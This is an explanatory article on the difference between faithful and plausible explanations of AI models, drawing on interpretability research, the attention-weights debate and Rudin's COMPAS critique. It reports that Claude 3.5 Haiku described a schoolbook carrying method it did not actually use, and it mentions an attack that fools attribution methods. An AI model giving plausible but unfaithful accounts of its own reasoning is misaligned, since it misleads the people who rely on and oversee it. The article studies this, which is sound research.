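# Faithfulness and plausibility as separate criteria for explanations of AI models

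## What faithful and plausible mean, and how an explanation can be one without the other

People who rely on an AI model, or who have to check it, often want to know why it produced a particular output, such as why a bank's software scored a loan applicant as a bad risk or why a chatbot suggested one diagnosis over another. Researchers judge explanations of these outputs by two standards. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model produced its output. It is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing or reasonable. An explanation can meet either standard and fail the other. Researchers worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, because readers have no reason to doubt them.

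Engineers train a neural network by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its outputs on example data are good, rather than writing its rules by hand. Training leaves no readable record of the method the network ends up using. Any explanation has to compress that method into something a person can understand, and it may get the method wrong. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) define an explanation broadly, as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. They deliberately leave open whether the explanation is correct.

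### What explanations look like

A program that labels film reviews positive or negative might label "The movie was boring but visually ok" as negative. The example review comes from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024).

A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to the output. Here "boring" might score high, "ok" might count slightly the other way, and "the" might score close to zero. Software often shows the scores as a heatmap over the text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to calculate them: deleting or masking each word in turn and measuring how much the output changes, calculating how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word, or fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour on inputs similar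 to that sentence.

A *rationale* marks a span of the text as the reason, without giving scores. In this case, the span is the word "boring". Either a person or a program can mark one. Programs most commonly do this by keeping only the top-scoring words of an attribution, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026).

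A *self-explanation* is a language model's own written account of its answer, such as "The reviewer calls the film boring, and decent visuals do not make up for that." The model may write it before or after the answer. Only text written before the answer, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, can influence what the model answers.

Two further forms of explanation concern the inside of the network. For each input, each layer of a network computes a long list of numbers called activations, and researchers search these for units that respond to something recognisable. A *feature label* is a short text saying what such a unit responds to. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) labelled units in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, by reading text on which each unit was active. They grouped several units under the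 heading "Texas", including one that responded to Texan law and government in particular, so the short label loses some detail.

A *circuit* is a part of the network that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues traced a path from units for Dallas to units for Texas, which combined with units for "capital" to make "Austin" more likely. They then made an *intervention*, a deliberate change to see its effect on the output. They suppressed the Texas units and switched on California units, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". As well as this two-step path, they found direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

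All these examples are *local* explanations, which cover the model's behaviour near one input. A *global* explanation covers its behaviour over all inputs. An explanation is *post-hoc* if a separate method produces it after the model is trained. The designers of an *inherently interpretable* model instead intend its own workings to serve as the explanation.

### The two definitions

The usual reference for the distinction is Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg took the two terms from earlier work and complained that many papers conflated the two or did not specify which one they were measuring. They list fidelity, transparency, accountability and descriptive accuracy among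 the names that other researchers had used for faithfulness or something close to it. In research on summarisation, "faithfulness" means that the output agrees with a source text, a different property that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) classifies under "input faithfulness".

Plausibility depends on who is reading, while faithfulness depends only on how the explanation relates to the model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning. Plausibility also differs from being easy to understand, which Phillips and colleagues require of "meaningful" explanations, because a reader can understand an explanation and still think it absurd. Sun adds a further standard,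 utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a better decision.

### All four combinations in one classifier

Suppose the film-review program has a list of word weights, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and outputs "negative" if the total is below zero. "Boring" has a weight of −2, "ok" has +1 and "superb" has +2. "Tuesday" has −3 because the harshest critic in the training data published on Tuesdays. Every other word has a weight of zero, including "slow", which appeared as often in praise as in complaints in the training reviews. The list is a complete global explanation of this program, so one can check any local explanation against it.

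The review "The movie was boring but visually ok" scores −2 + 1 = −1. A second review, "Saw it Tuesday: slow start, superb film", scores −3 + 2 = −1. The program classifies both as negative. The four explanations below each give one word as the reason.

| Review | Word named as the reason | Faithful? | Plausible? | Total without that word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boring but visually ok | "boring" | yes | yes | +1, output flips |
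| Boring but visually ok | "movie" | no | no | −1, no change |
| Slow start, superb film | "Tuesday" | yes | no | +2, output flips |
| Slow start, superb film | "slow" | no | yes | −1, no change |

For the second review, no single word could be both a faithful and a plausible explanation, because only "Tuesday" pushed the total down. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that whether a faithful explanation looks sensible depends on whether the model works in a sensible way. Anyone who grades explanations by how sensible they look will prefer "slow" to "Tuesday" and miss the fault in the program.

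A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do real harm when the stakes are high. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Lending law in the United States already addresses a version of this problem. A lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues note that without such a requirement, a lender could give an innocuous reason when it had really refused credit because of a protected characteristic.

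### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A neural network has no list of weights that a person can read in this way, so checking whether an explanation is faithful requires examining the inside of the model. The best-known example of this involves an addition problem.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that uses 30 million units instead of the network's own neurons. The neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to have several unrelated functions. They then gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced which units influenced which others as it produced the answer. To see what each unit did, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the sums for which the unit was active. For instance, a unit that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 produces a regular grid of points.

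They found parallel paths. One works at low precision. Units for adding something near 57 feed a unit for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a unit for sums near 92. Another path handles the last digits, using what amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, where a 6 and a 9 give a sum ending in 5. The paths then combine to give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

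The researchers tested this picture by suppressing some of the units. When they suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, so only the last digit changed. Suppressing the units for a number ending in 9 fit this picture less well, giving 91 where the same logic would suggest 92. They also found that the model used the 6-and-9 unit in text that looks nothing like a sum. In one academic citation, the model predicted 1995 as the year for volume 36 of a journal whose count starts from 1959. When they swapped in the unit for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

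The researchers got the model's own account by asking for it. In a chat, the model first answered 95 and then, when asked how it got there, wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens to make 9, which is the method that schools teach. To check whether the model had used that method in the chat and the other one on the bare sum, the researchers repeated the tracing on the chat prompt, working back from the 95, and found the same set of units.

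The self-explanation is plausible but largely unfaithful as a description of the process. It may be partly faithful, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. But the tracing shows no carrying, because the tens digit comes from a rough estimate of size. Nobody could have caught this by comparing answers, since the carrying method also gives 95 and agrees with the model on every sum the model gets right. As a stand-in for the model, the carrying method would have high *fidelity*, meaning that it gives the same outputs, but it would still misdescribe how the model gets them.

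Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model describes a method it did not use because it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide. Its explanation therefore need not match its calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier identified the same risk in systems that train a separate component on human-written explanations, since this training makes the text plausible but does not guarantee that it is faithful.

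The internal account is also an explanation, and Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Their tracing describes the stand-in, which reproduces the original imperfectly, so they treat each traced path as a hypothesis until interventions on the real model support it. They got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For arithmetic, at least, other work supports the internal account. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) cites research in which language models solved arithmetic with a bag of heuristics and no general algorithm. It also reports that a small Llama model trained on addition failed when the numbers had more digits, which is hard to reconcile with a general carrying procedure.

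### Faithful explanations of wrong answers

An explanation's faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct. The answer 95 is correct, but the explanation that came with it was unfaithful. When the program wrongly called the favourable Tuesday review negative, "Tuesday" was a faithful explanation of the mistake. Phillips and colleagues therefore separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. Plausibility doesn't depend on a correct answer either, since *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing whether or not the model was correct.

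A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should therefore normally look wrong, which is much of its value. A reader who sees "Tuesday" can tell immediately that there is a mistake, whereas "slow" makes the error look like a judgement call. An exception is when the error is in a fact the reader cannot check. If a model had stored Houston as the capital of Texas, then "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Houston" would be a faithful explanation, and it would look fine to anyone who did not know the real capital.

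People are not good at telling faithful explanations from plausible ones unaided. In a user study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, which is close to a question about faithfulness. The model's reasoning traces ranked last, with 56.5% of responses calling them helpful, while after-the-fact explanations generated independently of that reasoning ranked first. Participants seem to have rated how good the explanation sounded. The more an explanation convinced them that the answer was right, the worse they became at noticing wrong answers. According to the study, this does not mean that unhelpful explanations make people better at judging answers. Those explanations lowered trust in right and wrong answers alike, which helped because most of the answers they accompanied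 were wrong.

### Where researchers part ways

Researchers broadly share these definitions but disagree about what follows from them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness must exclude human judgement. Some researchers hold that explanations added to a black-box model can never be fully faithful, and others that faithfulness comes in degrees and varies across inputs. Another view is that a faithful explanation is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model whose variables map onto the network's internal states. Still others argue that explanations must also make sense to people.

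Researchers disagree on five questions. Is agreement with human rationales any evidence of faithfulness? Does training explanations for human approval make them less faithful? Are the written labels of neurons and activations trustworthy? Is there a single correct description of what a network computes? Do researchers who work on attributions, rationales and circuits mean the same thing by "faithfulness"?

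## The view that faithfulness must be tested without human judgement

Researchers often evaluate an explanation by showing it to people and asking whether it helped. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) warned that this would steer the field towards explanations that match what readers already believe. Herman separated *descriptive* explanations, which follow the model as closely as their format allows, from *persuasive* ones, which follow it less closely to suit the reader. People understand and trust a model more when it fits their expectations. When those expectations are wrong, an explanation can get a better rating by departing from the model to match them. Herman expected publishing to amplify the problem, because the best-rated methods get published and other researchers then copy them.

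Herman wanted to postpone human evaluation, not abandon it. For example, researchers would first fit a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions) 40 levels deep to the model and check it by calculation alone. They would then cut the tree to ten levels so that people could follow it, and test the shorter version on users. This would show them how much accuracy they had given up for readability. But Herman's calculation compares the tree's outputs with the model's, so it measures fidelity. The schoolbook carrying method would pass this test as an explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, because it gives the same answer, even though the model uses a different method.

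### The argument for leaving people out

Jacovi and Goldberg, who cite Herman for the distinction, turned the warning into a rule that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. They argue that to judge whether an explanation matches the process inside a model, a person would have to know that process, and someone who knew it would not need the explanation. Everyone else can only compare the explanation with what they would expect a sensible model to do, which is a judgement of plausibility. Answer keys of faithful explanations written by people fail for the same reason.

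The rule also covers gold labels, the answers that people have marked as correct. Explanations have to cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test built on correct answers brings in a human view of what the model should have done. What a model does can differ greatly from what people expect. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time. A person would need the question, so a faithful explanation of this model would often look wrong to a human grader.

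Jacovi and Goldberg also reject better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they rely on the model at the right times and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Such a system is unrealistic because it would need to know when the model was wrong, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would have a weaker version of the same effect.

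The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's courtroom example could be satisfied with a false explanation, so asking judges for ratings would not reveal the error. Jacovi and Goldberg also cite work in which even experts trusted explanations too readily, so technical training offers limited protection.

Goldberg later helped test the claim that people cannot judge faithfulness. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people, nearly all of them graduates, 50 questions about text that two models had written while solving school maths problems. Each question marked one sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences the model had needed in order to write it. The researchers knew the answer because they had deleted the earlier sentences one at a time and made the model write the marked sentence again. Participants chose correctly 29%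 of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right 40% of the time.

These numbers probably overstate the problem. In one question, about a man running 60-metre sprints, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" rather than the earlier sentence that gave the sprint's length. The problem itself also gave the length, so the model did not need that earlier sentence. Participants may have looked for the source of the information, while the test measured what led the model to write the marked sentence at that point. Scores also differed between the models, at 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. Still, people reading a model's reasoning can rely only on their ordinary sense of what follows from what,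 and that sense was unreliable in this experiment.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument against human judges applies only to people who do not know what a faithful explanation of the model would include, such as ordinary participants in a user study. Anyone can grade explanations of the film-review program in the previous section by reading its word weights. People can also grade explanations of a model they have built or altered so that they know in advance what a faithful one would include.

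### Three assumptions behind the tests

If people cannot supply the right answer, a test needs a substitute for the unknown process. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions that other researchers had used as this substitute in their tests, but did not endorse them.

Under the *model assumption*, two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This assumption supports two tests. In the first, researchers reject an explanation method if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. In the second, called fidelity, they reject an explanation if it leads to outputs that differ from the model's. If a computer can't run the explanation, researchers can use forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation.

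The model assumption is right that the same process gives the same output for the same input, at least for models without randomness. But it also holds that models with the same outputs use the same process, which is false and leads testers to reject true explanations and accept false ones. For example, a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time always gives the same total as a program that multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result. A truthful method would explain the two programs differently, so the comparison test would reject it. And "it multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result" would have perfect fidelity as an explanation of the program that adds one number at a time.

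The comparison test gives the right result in some cases. Ju and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers added a component to a network. The component favours no answer over any other, so it does not change the predictions, but it is very sensitive to certain words. Attribution methods that measure sensitivity then highlight those words, although the words did not influence the predictions. The researchers can fairly fault the method here because they know how they built the component, and the matching predictions alone would not have been enough evidence.

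The *prediction assumption* is that a model reasons the same way about two similar inputs if it makes the same decision on both, and differently if its decisions differ. Testers who accept it make a small change to an input, check that the output has stayed the same, and reject the explanation method if its explanation has changed. Ju and colleagues built a counterexample from a sentiment classifier in two parts. The first part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the second sees only those words and decides whether the sentence is positive or negative. They then replaced up to 10% of the words with near-synonyms, keeping only changes that did not alter the prediction. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version in which the first part selected none of the words it had originally selected, even when synonyms counted as the same word. The second part had reached the same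 decision from entirely different words, so an explanation that stayed the same would have been wrong.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. It underlies the use of heatmaps and justifies erasure tests, in which researchers delete the words that a heatmap scores highly and expect the output to change. Suppose a program calls a review positive if it contains "superb" or "brilliant", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the output, so a tester who deletes one word at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though they are the only words the program looks for. The outcome also depends on how the tester removes a word. Ju and colleagues compared three attribution methods and could make any of them rank first by choosing whether to delete words, replace them with likely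 alternatives, or blank out the unimportant ones.

### The dispute over attention

A dispute in 2019 shows what happens when two groups test the same kind of explanation under different assumptions. It concerned *attention*, a component of many language networks. The networks in question compute a list of numbers, called a state, for each word of a text. The attention component gives each state a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted sum

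α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ,

where h₁ is the state for the first word and α₁ is its weight. Researchers had taken to displaying the weights as a heatmap and treating the heaviest words as the reason for the prediction.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's output. The tasks were classifying film reviews, news stories, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used mainly recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions. They first compared each word's attention weight with how sensitive the output was to that word and how much the output changed when the word was removed. They scored the agreement between the rankings on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. For long film reviews, attention's agreement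 was about 0.37 with sensitivity and 0.30 with deletion. For telling hockey posts from baseball posts, it was around 0.1.

Jain and Wallace kept a trained network's states fixed and replaced its attention weights. One negative review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the network had put most of its attention on "waste". They found another set of weights that put the attention on "was" and gave the same score, 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many examples in most of the datasets. The clearest exception was hospital summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicated the diagnosis and moving attention off them did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heatmap of attention weights should not be taken as the reason for a prediction,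 since a very different heatmap fits the same prediction equally well.

This is partly because a recurrent network's state for each word also carries information from the words around it, so the state for "was" may already reflect "waste". When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and sensitivity on the long film reviews rose to about 0.65.

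Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the experiment with replaced weights. Jain and Wallace had made up those weights separately for each text instead of using the network component that normally computes them. An average film review in the data has 179 words and word fragments, which the network reduces to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same result.

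Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete rival networks. For each text, training minimised

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights),

so that the rival learned to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. A larger λ pushes the attention further apart. They worked only on tasks with two possible answers. They also set aside the two news datasets, because giving every word equal weight worked almost as well there as learned attention, and attention that a network does not need is a poor test of the question.

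The table shows their results for λ = 0.001. The F1 scores measure how well a network does the task, with 1 as the maximum. The distance between the two sets of attention weights can be at most about 0.69. For the last two columns, Wiegreffe and Pinter built the attention weights from each network into a simple model that sees each word in isolation.

| Task | Original network, F1 | Rival network, F1 | Distance between attention weights | Simple model with original's weights, F1 | Simple model with rival's weights, F1 |
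|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

On long film reviews, the rival did the task as well as the original with very different attention weights. On the diabetes task, using such different weights reduced its accuracy. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that rivals exist for some tasks, which should worry anyone who wants attention to give the one faithful explanation. They also concluded that the original weights had captured something real about which words matter, because the simple model usually did much worse with the rival's weights.

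In Jacovi and Goldberg's reading, Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, since they looked for different explanations of the same decision on a single text. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, because they compared two networks that make the same predictions. That assumption cannot support the conclusion that attention is unfaithful, because they had trained the second network to attend elsewhere and it may have worked in a different way, in which case the two heatmaps should differ. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) similarly objects that without knowing which explanations are plausible for a dataset, nobody can say whether the second network found a misleading explanation or another good one.

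The evidence in favour of attention is limited because Wiegreffe and Pinter scored the simple model against the correct answers. A high score therefore shows that the weights pick out words that are informative about the task, but not that the original network used those words. The scoring also brings gold labels back into the test. The rival networks may also not generalise to other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and sentence inference.

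Neither experiment settled whether attention weights are faithful. The strongest evidence against reading them as measures of word importance is that they agree only weakly with other measures in networks that mix information between words. Nobody disputed this finding, but Jain and Wallace warned against treating the other measures as the truth.

### Do the assumptions fail for large language models?

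Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three assumptions holds for large language models, so existing tests do not suit self-explanations. They object to the model assumption because the same model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs. This makes testing harder, but testers can manage it. Levy and colleagues made their models always choose the most likely next word, which removes the randomness of sampling. Where some variation remains, a tester can compare how often each answer comes up over many runs. The model assumption has a deeper fault, which is that it fails even without randomness, as it does for two programs that add whole numbers.

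They argue against the prediction assumption by pointing out that removing a comma can change a language model's output. This is consistent with the assumption, which implies that the reasoning changed along with the output, as it may well have. The example shows that inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model, so testers should not rely on their own sense of similarity. The cases that damage the assumption are those in Ju and colleagues' experiment, where the output stays the same but the process changes.

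Herrewijnen and colleagues make a better case against the linearity assumption. A language model may go on predicting a sentiment after researchers have removed every word that expresses one, or may refuse to answer because the damaged text looks odd. Its behaviour on the damaged text then reveals little about how it handled the original. They nevertheless accept that an unchanged prediction can count as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, if the removed words are the ones the explanation called important. But a model might use the word "superb" when it is present and guess the same sentiment when it is absent. An unchanged prediction shows that the model did not need the word, but it may still have used it.

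The objection is right that the assumptions fail, but they had mostly failed before large language models. Faithfulness still needs to be tested. Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations that people can act on, and they themselves say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

### What remains without a perfect test

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that current tests of self-explanations do not measure faithfulness. In one such test, researchers insert a word into the input. If the answer changes and the model's explanation does not mention the word, they count the explanation as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the test only compares outputs with other outputs. The model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal routes that happen to agree, so passing the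 test is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the tests gave different results.

*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input changes the model's output, researchers have learned that the model's process depends on that input. They can then check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. The paper adds that looking inside the model does not guarantee a sound test, because one well-known method for finding what a model knows often picked up unrelated features.

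Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different results. If an inserted word changed the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation has probably missed a cause. The tester has to assume only that the word did not work by shifting the model's focus to another part of the text, a much weaker assumption than that equal predictions mean equal reasoning. If the explanation mentions the word, the tester has learned little about whether the rest of it is true, so passing the test is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

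Researchers can also check how well a faithfulness test works. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to create pairs of explanations, one known to be faithful and the other unfaithful, and counts how often a test gives the faithful one the higher score. If a model answers "no" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored that she is a singer, an explanation that mentions her singing is faithful, and one that cites the number of albums she has sold is not. Nobody has to rate how convincing either explanation sounds. This approach assumes that the edit changed how the model reaches its answer in the way the researchers intended, which they can investigate for each edit.

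All of these procedures still require some human judgement, such as whether two inputs are similar or whether an explanation mentions an inserted word in different terms. Levy and colleagues used a language model to judge whether two sentences meant the same, then checked 200 of its verdicts by hand. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule allows such judgements because it excludes only judgements of how good the explanation is. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect any method to pass every test, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it on some inputs. They therefore asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is, rather than a verdict of faithful or not.

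## The view that explanations added to a black-box model cannot be fully faithful

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would do without simplified explanations altogether, at least when the stakes are high, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg would measure how faithful they are. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) urges courts, hospitals and lenders to use models that people can read directly. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret.

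### Why a simpler stand-in must be wrong somewhere

By an explanation, Rudin mostly means a second model that people can understand and that imitates the black box. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If the second model were completely faithful to the black box, it would equal the black box.
2. People could then use the second model by itself and would not need the black box.
3. People who explain a black box do still need it, so the second model does not equal it.
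4. The explanation therefore misrepresents the black box for some inputs.
5. Users cannot be certain which explanations are wrong, so they can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

Suppose a bank's model has decided 1,000 loan applications, and a short set of rules gives the same decision on 900 of them. For the other 100, the rules give the opposite decision, so they cannot explain what the model did. Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, nobody can trust them. That conclusion is too quick, because the bank can run both the rules and the model on every application and set aside the 100 where they disagree. The 900 matching decisions are more worrying, because the rules may still give a false reason for them and this check would not detect it.

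Rudin's separate point about those 900 is that a stand-in can match a model's outputs while using different features. Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who earns less than $20,000. In the bank's records, everyone below that line happens to be under 25, and everyone above it is older. The rule "refuse anyone under 25" then matches all 1,000 decisions, so it has 100% fidelity, but it gives age as the reason for refusals that depended only on income. Collecting more records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The bank would have to test an invented applicant, say a 24-year-old who earns $30,000, whom the model would accept and the rule would refuse.

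Testing with invented applicants would fix this example but would not guarantee faithfulness, as the two programs for adding whole numbers showed. The argument's first step therefore has a weakness, because a stand-in that always matched the black box could replace it without being a true account of how it worked. Rudin uses "fidelity" and "faithful" interchangeably when arguing that explanations must be wrong, and separates the two ideas only when discussing stand-ins that use different features from the black box.

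This argument does not apply to heatmaps, because they make no predictions to compare with the model's. Rudin objects instead that they leave out too much. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmap of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the heatmap for "transverse flute". A reader could see which part of the picture mattered but not how the network used it.

### What outsiders inferred about COMPAS

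Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its owner, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which describes its analysis of scores from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica used logistic regression, which estimates the odds of an outcome from a weighted sum of factors, to model whether each of 6,172 defendants got a medium or high score rather than a low one. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, type of charge and later reoffending, it found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. ProPublica wrote in its main article that this test had "isolated the effect of race".

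Rudin treats the regression as a stand-in for COMPAS and objects that the two may use different features. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these records, so a formula that includes race can reproduce the scores well even if COMPAS ignores race. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased.

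Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out part of the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum in which being older lowers the score. If that description were complete, the lowest score at each age should fall in a straight line as age rises, because the people with those scores have nothing else on their record to raise them. The researchers instead found a curve, and estimated that the violence score falls by about 0.2 points a year up to the age of 22 and by only 0.025 points a year after 48.

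The researchers subtracted the estimated effect of age from each COMPAS score and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race made little difference. For the general reoffending score, it reduced the best model's typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. The researchers hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

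Their evidence is not conclusive either, and they acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. They lacked data for the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, which they expected to be highly correlated with race. Adding race slightly improved the predictions in all eight of their comparisons, which is consistent with a weak dependence on race or on some of the missing items.

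They also fault ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published regression table uses three age bands. The bands have a similar weakness. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, and the regression treats these ages as the same because both fall in the 25 to 45 band. The reconstruction suggests that COMPAS gives the younger person a higher score, so some of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race.

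Northpointe's representatives replied that the guide's formula was informal and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this reply as a sign that they were right about the curve. Outsiders still do not know whether, or how much, COMPAS depends on race.

The dispute supports Rudin's point that reproducing a model's outputs does not establish which features the model uses. It is weaker evidence that complicated models are hard to explain, because COMPAS is apparently not complicated. Rudin acknowledges that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. ProPublica had only past scores to work with, and its task would have been much easier if it could have run the software on invented defendants.

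### A three-rule alternative

Rudin's advice to replace black boxes is practical only if readable models predict as well. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a group that included Rudin, wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

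The constant λ sets the price of an extra rule. At the value they used, 0.005, a rule has to correct the predictions for about 31 of the 6,217 people in the training data to earn its place. Using the Broward County records, the program typically produced a list that predicts a new offence within two years for anyone who is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, or
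- of any age with more than three prior offences,

and predicts no new offence for everyone else.

The researchers repeated the search ten times, each time testing the resulting list on a tenth of the records, which they had kept out of the search. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time on the same people, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Results varied by almost two percentage points from one round to the next, so the half-point difference is too small to show that either was more accurate. Neither result is impressive, since predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54% of the time.

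The comparison somewhat favours the rules, because CORELS learned them from Broward County data and Northpointe did not design COMPAS around those records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also reports an important mistake in ProPublica's files on two-year reoffending. Such a mistake affects the measured accuracy of both methods, but only CORELS could fit its rules to the flawed data. Rudin also overstates the complexity of COMPAS by saying it uses more than 130 factors. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that most of the 137 questionnaire items are not used in the risk score, and Rudin and colleagues later put the number used in the violence score at 26 or fewer.

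These corrections do not undo the main result that three rules did about as well as the commercial product. Rudin and colleagues value the list because people can see what it computes and criticise it, but they do not recommend that courts adopt it.

The rule list also shows the problem with inferring a model's features from its outputs. It doesn't use race, and when Angelino and colleagues offered the program rules that mentioned race, it selected none. Yet both the rule list and COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders much more often than white defendants. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, ProPublica found that COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Such a gap matters whatever its cause, but it doesn't reveal whether race is an input.

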